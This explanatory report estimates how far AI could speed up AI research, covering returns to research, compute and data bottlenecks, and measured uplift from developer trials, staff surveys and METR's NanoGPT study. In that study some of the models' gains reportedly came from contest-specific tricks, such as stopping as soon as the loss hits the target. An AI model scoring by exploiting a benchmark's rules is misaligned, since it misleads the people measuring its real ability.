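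This result depends heavily on the initial speed-up. A constant pace six times today's would produce six years of software progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden spread the initial speed-up evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 32, which puts it above 6 about 60 per cent of the time. The simulation would therefore give roughly the same probability of three years' progress in one year even if research never sped up or slowed down after the initial jump.

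At the median values, research barely speeds up further. The simulation lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling of software efficiency, until r reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is a 10¹⁰-fold improvement, r falls below 1 once efficiency has improved about 46-fold. Thirty copies at 30 times human speed provide 900 times as much labour, and an 8-fold speed-up from that implies an exponent on labour of about 0.3. With that exponent, the pace of research rises by only about a tenth before it starts to fall.

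The estimate that progress has a roughly 60 per cent chance of accelerating after the jump also comes from a chosen range, since 58 per cent of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale. Davidson and Houlden describe the work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They still conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as today, and possibly more than 10 times, but wouldn't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how developers build AI. Thirty years of progress at the recent rate would require a 10³⁰-fold gain in efficiency, far beyond their highest limit.

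Chan and colleagues estimate that growth in efficiency could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of A then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

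By then, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that compute and data never hold back research, that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, and that r stays constant. Efficiency needs to rise only a few hundredfold, so a limit on software efficiency far above that would not change the result.

The most doubtful assumption is the λ of 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, although λ is usually included in the formula because researchers duplicate one another's work. With the same r and starting pace but a λ of 0.6, growth takes almost three years to become ten times faster, and A has to rise nearly a million-fold. The estimate of a year and a half therefore depends on an exponent that can't be estimated reliably from the data.

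In another respect, the estimate is cautious because it starts from today's pace, with no initial jump. Chan and colleagues separately calculate how many researchers AI could replace. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per task gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people leading developers now employ.

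If the workforce rose from 2,000 to 2 million, Jones's formula predicts that research would become about 63 times as fast with a λ of 0.6 and almost 16,000 times as fast with a λ of 1.40. Economists have tested the formula mostly on growth of a few per cent a year. It also sets no limit on how much work can happen in parallel, so it predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress at once, even though some problems have to be solved in sequence and experiments take time.

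## What could hold back AI-driven research?

Jones's formula sets no limit on what a larger research workforce can do. But a developer that suddenly had a million AI researchers would have no more chips for their experiments than before. Some tasks might still need people, and training data might run short. How much any of these shortages would slow research depends on how well a plentiful input can replace the scarce one.

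### How well can labour replace experiments?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. If researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses four times as much compute per researcher when σ is 2, and about 1.4 times as much when σ is 0.5. Inputs are *substitutes* if σ is above 1 and *complements* if it is below 1.

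Suppose research needs labour and experimental compute in equal weight, and both start at 1. AI then raises labour to 1,000 while compute stays at 1. If the two combine as a geometric mean, output rises to √(1,000 × 1), or about 32. If they combine as a harmonic mean, output is

2 ÷ (1/1,000 + 1/1) = 1.998

so a thousandfold increase in labour doesn't quite double it.

| σ | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
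|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (harmonic mean) | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor (σ) is below 1, a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on research output, but that ceiling can be high. At σ = 0.8, a shortage of compute would eventually stop research from speeding up, but only after its pace had increased a lot.

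Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how σ affects growth when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the condition for growth to keep speeding up is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's weight. If σ is below 1, growth can't keep speeding up unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find it implausible that ideas would get easier to find, because human researchers could then set off an intelligence explosion without AI.

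The middle case already requires a high r. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used OpenAI's 2024 budget to estimate compute's weight in research at about two-thirds. That leaves one-third for labour, so r would have to exceed 3, but their central estimates of r for three subfields of AI were only 1.2 to 1.9.

### What developers' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four developers: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25. If companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute, the mix should follow relative prices:

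ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The slope of this line is σ, which Whitfill and Wu estimated at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, companies increased their compute per employee more than proportionally. With a σ that high, AI labour could easily make up for a shortage of chips.

But this treats a given amount of compute as equally useful to researchers however large the leading models become. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, they need more compute for each experiment as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that counts experiments instead of FLOP:

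number of frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x is how many times smaller than full size an experiment can be and still give a reliable answer, so if a thousandth of full size is enough, x is 1,000. In this version the estimate of σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

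The same history supports both answers because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a full-size experiment rose. If a FLOP becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow a thousandfold, a full-size experiment becomes a hundred times as expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. They would do this if compute could replace staff and had become cheaper, as it did per FLOP. They would also do it if they couldn't do without compute and it had become more expensive, as it did per experiment.

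Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong. Epoch AI's estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute went into final runs suggests a very different ratio. The error would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The staff counts also include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and sites such as Glassdoor.

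The FLOP-based estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years since 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while the original estimate is above it. In practice the difference might not matter for a long time. With equal weights and a σ of 0.89, a thousandfold increase in labour still raises output about 16-fold, and the ceiling is more than 300 times the starting output.

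The experiment-based estimate stayed near or below zero in every check. In its favour, Whitfill and Wu also point out that adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed σ completely, which shouldn't have happened if the FLOP-based version were right. That counts against the FLOP-based version, but it doesn't show that the experiment-based estimate is accurate.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

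Even if σ is close to zero, researchers could loosen the limit by making better use of small experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that x makes no difference as long as it is constant. But if AI researchers could learn as much from a run at one ten-thousandth of full size as a run at one-thousandth reveals today, the same chips would support ten times as many useful experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, as they do with scaling laws, and think further research could plausibly improve these predictions.

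AI could also choose experiments better. If one in 50 tested ideas works now, and AI raises that to one in 10, the same compute yields five times as many successes. This gain has a limit too, since even perfect choices would yield only 50 times as many successes as today.

More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the final training run in the same proportion. By themselves, they therefore allow a better model but don't increase the number of frontier experiments. Small runs can also be misleading, since the best method at low compute isn't always the best at high compute.

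Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now be more informative than further analysis of historical data. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress each group makes. They also suggest testing whether methods discovered in small runs still work in larger ones. The largest tests would need as much compute as a leading model, so only a few companies could run them.

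Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well as compute, perhaps using AI agents in place of people to save money. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still, but their answers would reveal little about how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights and the same compute, twice the researchers would raise output by 33 per cent under a harmonic mean, 41 per cent under a geometric mean and 50 per cent if the inputs were perfect substitutes. Few managers could tell these apart. The differences are larger with ten times the researchers, when output would be 1.8, 3.2 or 5.5 times as high, but few managers have seen a team grow tenfold with the same compute.

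### Tasks that still need people

Human work can be a bottleneck in the same way as compute. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into many tasks. (He is not the Charles Jones whose growth formula appeared earlier.) In his model, AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the tasks it doesn't perform hold back the rest. The model's laboratory has a fixed budget. It uses a machine for a task only if the machine is cheaper than a person, then divides its money between tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

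If research tasks combine as a harmonic mean and machines take a third of the budget, making machines infinitely productive at the tasks they already do would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. Progress would speed up by a factor of 1.5 because machine tasks would no longer cause any delay, and by another factor of 1.5 because the laboratory could move its machine budget to human tasks. If AI could improve only half of the machine tasks in this way, because the others needed equipment such as microscopes, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

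Progress speeds up much more when AI also takes over work that people do now. The table assumes infinitely productive AI and uses Jones's formula. The last column shows what would happen if the laboratory couldn't move money or staff to the remaining tasks.

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Speed of progress | Speed if money and staff can't move |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
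| 25% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 3 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 15 times |

An AI developer would probably fall between the two columns at first. It can give engineers new work quickly, but an engineer who used to write code may not be good at choosing experiments.

Automating a large share of research tasks won't speed up progress much if AI is only slightly better or cheaper than people. Suppose machines do half of all tasks, at a quarter of what people would cost. If they took over the other half with the same cost advantage, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. To make progress ten times as fast, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive if they took over 60 per cent of the remaining human tasks, or about ten times as productive if they took over 80 per cent.

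These results depend on the harmonic mean. Jones supports it with an earlier study he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found roughly this relation in the median field. But that study compared the people on research teams, not people and machines. Jones also gives an example from economics. A computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't advanced at nearly that rate.

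AI research may be less constrained than economics. Jones expects very capable AI to speed up progress enormously in fields where almost all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, and much less in fields that depend on experiments. AI research involves both thinking and experiments.

The share of tasks left to people can also change. In Jones's formula, if AI is infinitely productive, progress becomes four times as fast each time that share halves. A share fixed at 10 per cent limits the speed of progress, but the limit rises as the share shrinks. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. New tools can also create tasks for people, such as checking what AI has done.

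Jones proposes directly measuring the share of research tasks AI can do, by dividing real projects into tasks that can be graded separately. The PaperBench benchmark divides the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 such tasks. In 2025, Jones reported that the best AI could do 21 per cent of them. Newer models have made that figure out of date, and replication doesn't include deciding what to study.

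### Can AI supply its own data?

More AI researchers would achieve little if progress depended on data they couldn't produce. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge argues that few changes to methods have had a massive effect in recent years. His examples of those that have are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and mid-training, an extra stage on selected data between pre-training and post-training. Both depend heavily on their datasets. He thinks most smaller changes, such as a better way of adjusting a model's weights, have a tiny effect compared with better data.

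Cunningham and colleagues cite *Algorithmic progress in language models* for the opposite view. On their reading, most algorithmic progress has been *data-augmenting*, meaning that newer methods let a model learn as much from one token as older methods did from several. If a new method doubles what a model learns from each token, 4 trillion tokens are as useful as 8 trillion were before. By the Chinchilla formula, the lowest loss any model could reach with that text then falls from 1.81 to 1.79. Research could therefore make up for a shortage of text.

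The two views conflict less than they appear to. *Algorithmic progress in language models* relied on the results of existing models, in which better text and better methods look the same because both increase how much a model learns per token. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* separated the two in experiments and found that better text saved more compute than better methods, though only in small models.

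Data have therefore probably contributed a great deal, but this would hold back AI-driven research only if AI couldn't improve the data. AI can filter text, but new text is harder to get. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain the current rate of progress after 2028. Human experts may also be unable to write useful examples for models that are better than they are.

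Reinforcement learning avoids both problems, because the model learns from its own attempts. But it needs *training environments*, which consist of practice tasks, the software the model works in, and a way to score the result. Cunningham and colleagues think people are only beginning to learn how to build good ones, and that AI could help.

Besides building an environment, a developer must score every attempt made in it. A program can check a mathematical proof quickly, but scoring an attempt to make AI training faster means running the training. At 100 chip-hours per attempt and $2 per chip-hour, a million attempts would cost $200 million. A developer with plenty of AI labour but few chips would therefore worsen its shortage of compute if it solved its shortage of data this way. In biology, scoring may require a laboratory experiment that takes weeks, however much AI labour or compute is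 available.

### When AI improves mainly at improving AI

These differences in feedback could make progress very uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to optimise AI and are all that the research loop requires, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy.

The growth rate of broad capability equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the percentage gain in broad capability from each one per cent gain in efficiency. In the earlier example with an r of 2, each doubling of efficiency raised its growth rate by 23 per cent. If each doubling also reduced the capability gain from each one per cent gain in efficiency by 30 per cent, research would keep speeding up, but broad capability would grow 14 per cent more slowly after each doubling (1.23 × 0.7 ≈ 0.86), so most users would see progress slow down.

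Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while a lack of data could hold back practical skills. The boundary isn't sharp, since mathematics and much of programming are also easy to check and would probably speed up too. A narrow system might discover a method that lets models learn from very few examples while in use, which would quickly improve their broad capabilities.

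Benjamin Jones describes a further obstacle to faster economic growth. Industries depend on one another, so the ones that improve slowly affect total growth more than the ones that improve quickly. Bottlenecks therefore slow progress within each field of research and then again when the results are combined across the economy.

### Bursts that stall

Even an acceleration in narrow capabilities could be brief if AI improves only some components of training. In the earlier example, AI could improve only one of two processes that each used half the compute, so training could never become more than twice as efficient.

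A twofold gain is worth about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or less than four months of progress at the recent pace. If the process that AI can improve initially used 90 per cent of the compute, the gain could be at most tenfold, worth 15 points or about a year of progress. AI might deliver those gains in a few weeks, during which outsiders could easily mistake them for the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

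Some components also have little room to improve. If the programs that carry out a model's basic calculations use 50 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed, research can at most double their efficiency on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making inference faster, and less with new network designs, which take a lot of resources to test.

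They also describe a METR study from July 2026 in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Interviews with people who had worked on the same problem suggested that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on inference and experiments. These results fit what Cunningham and Manish Shetty call an apple-picking model, in which agents quickly find the easy improvements and then gain little from further searching. However, they come from a single run on one task, and other problems may offer more room for improvement.

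A better model may find improvements that its predecessor missed, or work on a different component, and so start another burst. If new models arrive before each burst fades, research could keep speeding up for much longer than a single burst. Otherwise, research would slow down between models, no matter how many copies of the current model the developer ran.

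## How much does AI speed up AI research today?

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI raises the output of researchers or engineers. With an uplift of 2, a person gets twice as much done as without AI. Published estimates range from slightly below 1 to about 13, partly because they measure different things. With AI, a programmer may finish tasks three times as fast but produce only twice as much value in a month, and the company's research may speed up by even less.

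### What people get done with AI

The most reliable way to measure uplift is a trial that randomly assigns when people may use AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on their own projects. Tasks took them 19 per cent longer with AI. Dubach gives the confidence interval as 2 to 39 per cent in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. Those tools are long out of date, but it still matters that the developers misjudged AI's effect by roughly 40 percentage points, believing it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

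A second trial, which METR published in February 2026, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Dubach reports that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for developers from the first trial and by 4 per cent for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include a slowdown. The trial probably understated the gain, because between 30 and 50 per cent of developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. METR (2026) is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay to address this.

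Records of people's work are cheaper to collect than trial data. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long tasks in 5,305 transcripts would have taken without AI. The transcripts came from seven METR staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By these estimates, the work would apparently have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. METR treats such figures as an upper bound, since people use AI most where it helps most and take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

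METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. Building an interactive dashboard with AI in a fraction of the usual time, for example, is a large gain in speed but a small gain in value if the project hardly needed one. The median estimate was a factor of 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the question's wording. Under one wording, respondents put the value gain at a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027.

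Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may favour enthusiasts. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the lowest gains. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Anthropic's staff reported a productivity uplift of about 4x from Claude Mythos Preview in a poll of 130 people. The company published the result in April 2026 in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds it unclear what the figure means. Taken literally, it would mean that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. Other answers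 in the system card were more modest. METR (2026) notes that only 4 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of improvements to the software around it.

Company records avoid the problem of self-reporting. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that they merged each month. The company reached that target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and kept rising with use, to about double after nine months. With stricter controls for company-wide trends, the gain was 1.5-fold. Because the company put no limit on AI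 use, He and colleagues regard the result as closer to an upper bound than an average for the industry.

| Measure | People | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task, early 2025 trial | 16 open-source developers | 0.84 |
| Time per task, late 2025 trial | 57 developers | 1.04 to 1.22 |
| Value of work, self-reported | 349 technical workers | 1.4 to 2 |
| Speed of work, self-reported | 349 technical workers | 3 |
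| Productivity, self-reported | 130 Anthropic staff | about 4 |
| Pull requests per month | 802 developers at one company | 1.5 to 2 |

### AI's share of the work

Anthropic also publishes how much of its work AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

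AI's share of the work can rise much faster than output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests went from almost none to about 90 per cent of the total. If developers had kept writing as many pull requests themselves, output would have risen tenfold, but it only doubled. Most of AI's work therefore replaced work people would otherwise have done.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's 26 per cent. If staff did as much as before and AI's work was added to theirs, total output would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times what staff produced alone. The true figure is higher if AI also helped with the other 74 per cent, and lower if AI took over tasks from staff or did work that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

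Some evidence suggests that AI is improving at research judgement as well as coding. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's decisions were better than the researchers' decisions 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. AI is still weak at debugging. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

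### Why more code need not mean more progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this would mean for a researcher's total output. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

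Eight times the code then raises output by √8, or 2.83.

This answer depends little on how well code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers won't write eight times as much code unless AI makes coding extremely fast, which would also leave them much more time for everything else. If it substitutes well, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller coding speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold increase.

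| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Coding speed-up needed | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

The calculation counts every line of code as equally useful. Kwa expects AI to speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Adjusting for this lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.

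Some of the new code has little value. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for one check, which they would never have done by hand. People may also write more code because it has become more fun. Kwa still estimates that the uplift at Anthropic is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Code also needs checking. At the company He and colleagues studied, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Quality didn't visibly suffer, as developers later reversed or fixed changes at about the same rate as before. But METR's *Notes* includes a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

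Even a real gain in researchers' output doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed of research = researchers' output^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of about 3.5 doubles its speed. By the same formula, a threefold yearly increase in compute makes research 1.6 times as fast each year. Coding agents to date would then have sped up research only slightly more than one year's growth in compute does.

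Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that AI's effect was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace of progress. It added that the gains were mainly in engineering rather than research judgement. The claim of less than a doubling is hard to reconcile with the 4-fold figure from Anthropic's staff, which would make research 2.1 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. If labour had a weight of only one-third, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's budget, research would be 1.6 times as fast, and both the claim and the staff figure could be true.

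Amodei has also been more cautious than his staff. In February 2026 he put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 per cent, up from about 5 per cent six months earlier, according to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By Greenblatt's formula, the February estimate corresponds to an uplift of 1.3 to 1.4. Staff who assessed Claude Opus 4.6, then new, gave a median uplift of 2.

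### What can AI achieve on its own?

Surveys can't separate AI's contribution from that of the people using it. METR's July 2026 NanoGPT study avoids this problem by testing AI agents without human help. It is based on a public contest to train NanoGPT to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes, in 82 steps. Two of them estimated that six of their improvements together took about 140 hours and shortened training by 9.8 per cent. METR used these answers, and an AI model's estimates for the other steps, to estimate that each 1 per cent reduction in training time took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500.

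METR then compared people with AI using the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. AI is the better buy only below that budget. Each of six models worked alone for up to five days with 32 H100 chips and up to $10,000 to spend on chips and inference. At METR's rate, $10,000 spent on people would have bought a 4 per cent improvement.

Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5 per cent, which gives it a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1 per cent, which gives it a horizon of $2,300. The apparent gains from Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 did not recur when METR repeated the measurements.

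The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from tricks that suit only this contest, such as stopping as soon as the loss reaches the target. GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants, most of them small changes to the same few settings. It also rewrote how the program loads its data, which the maintainer called the "coolest one" of the ideas.

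These horizons depend heavily on what human work costs.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $2,500 is probably too low because it leaves out the published research that the volunteers drew on and the time they spent discussing ideas. That makes AI look worse than it should. METR also thinks its set-up wasted money, since experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of most runs' costs. But a cheaper set-up probably wouldn't have raised the total improvement, because the models were running out of ideas. All their gains are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that METR estimates people have put into the contest.

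The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study left out newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. As of 16 November 2026, METR's *Notes*, its list of informal research updates, included no repeat of the test with newer models. The study also measured AI without human help, and a researcher who knows when to use AI might do better than either AI or the researcher alone.

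### Why AI can win early and still fall behind

Even if $1,000 spent on AI buys more than $1,000 spent on people, a developer may not be able to do all its research with AI. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, people are slower than AI but can also reach apples that AI can't.

Suppose a program has many possible improvements worth 1 per cent each, and AI can find only 20 of them. For every $1,000 spent, AI finds half of those 20 that are still left, while people can find any of the program's improvements for $2,500 each.

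| Total spent on AI | Found by AI | Cost of finding the same number with people |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | $25,000 |
| $2,000 | 15 | $37,500 |
| $5,000 | 19.4 | $48,400 |
| $50,000 | 20 | $50,000 |

The expenditure horizon is $50,000, but the developer should switch from AI to people after spending $5,000, having saved about $43,400. The next $1,000 spent on AI would find only 0.3 improvements, while people would find 0.4 for the same money. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* also concludes that developers should spend on agents first and then on people, unless AI can do all of the research.

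The model also predicts that earlier work by AI leaves less for the next agent to find, but that earlier work by people doesn't change how AI compares with them. The first effect may have lowered the NanoGPT results slightly, because AI had already produced at least one of the improvements in METR's starting version.

Other tests show a similar pattern. Cunningham and colleagues describe system cards in which models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but passed few complex debugging tasks. An AI developer's research lasts far longer than 40 hours, and much of it starts after the easy improvements have been made.

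### Has the public record of discoveries sped up?

If AI were greatly speeding up the search for better algorithms, public records might show it. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven series of improvements, including NanoGPT, the chess program Stockfish and software for mathematical optimisation. None had clearly sped up by August 2026. Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year in playing strength since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. NanoGPT had received five credited contributions from AI by that month, which account for a fairly small share of its total progress.

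Computer security looks different. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 security flaws in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI found at least 18 of the 39. But disclosure counts overstate the change in what matters more, the number of flaws that attackers exploit. In the first half of 2026, newly disclosed flaws in all software rose by 45 per cent on the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to exploit rose by 10 per cent. That gap may narrow, because attacks often come months or years after a flaw is disclosed.

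METR finds the lack of acceleration in optimisation puzzling, because researchers reported in January that a simple AI system improved on the best known results in all five problems they tried. People may have spent far more on finding security flaws than on improving algorithms. AI companies may also be keeping their best methods secret. The few internal results they have published vary in size. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, while work by GPT-5.6 Sol made OpenAI's models generate tokens over 15 per cent more efficiently.

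### Is today's uplift enough for self-sustaining acceleration?

Cunningham and colleagues use the staff poll to check whether AI has reached their threshold, a gain of about 15 per cent in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. To meet the threshold, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

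Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with Claude Code in February 2025. Studies had not yet established any uplift at that time. If uplift rose from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, each point increased it by about 9 per cent (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). If it rose only to 2, the top of the range for value in METR's survey, each point increased it by about 4 per cent. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required an uplift of about 10.

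The comparison is inexact because the poll was about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are measured up to Opus 4.8. More importantly, the 4-fold uplift is in people's productivity, while the condition concerns all research effort, including compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that AI speeds up research less than it raises researchers' productivity. By Greenblatt's formula, a 4-fold uplift amounts to 2.1 times the research effort, or about 5 per cent per point.

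The threshold is just as uncertain. It falls to about 7 per cent if the returns to research effort (r) are 2.1 instead of 1, as they would be if algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort tripled. The table shows the product of the three elasticities in the condition, and progress keeps accelerating if that product is above 1.

| Assumption about uplift | Gain per ECI point | Result if r = 1 | Result if r = 2.1 |
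|---|---|---|---|
| 4, all of it counted as research effort | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4, after allowing for compute | 5% | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 2, all of it counted as research effort | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 2, after allowing for compute | 2% | 0.15 | 0.32 |

Only the most favourable combination passes, and both of its assumptions are doubtful. Staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and tenfold algorithmic progress is hard to reconcile with the ECI's recent rise unless training compute has hardly grown. Research effort may also be growing more than threefold now that developers run so many AI agents, which would lower r.

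But these are averages over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 2 from Opus 4.6 and about 4 from Mythos Preview. If that doubling were real and the two models were less than about 5 ECI points apart, it would meet the 15 per cent threshold before any allowance for compute. But fewer than 20 people answered the Opus 4.6 survey, so the difference may reflect who responded. METR asked the same people about both dates, and their estimates rose from 1.3 to 2 in a year when the best ECI score rose by about 15 points, which is only about 3 per cent per point.

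Cunningham and colleagues' second method uses their spending formula instead of surveys. It calculates the gain per ECI point as γ × S, where γ is between 0.15 and 0.3 and S is inference's share of research spending. With r at 1, S must be at least about half to reach the threshold. With r at 2.1, the share needed falls to between 24 and 49 per cent.

The formula gives another reason to doubt the staff poll. For each ECI point to add 9 per cent, as the poll implies, inference would already have to make up 29 to 58 per cent of research spending, but Cunningham and colleagues think its share is probably still low. At a share of 10 per cent, each point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent, close to what METR's survey implies. The poll could still be right if γ, which comes from studies of much older models, is now higher, or if developers spend far less on inference than it is worth to them.

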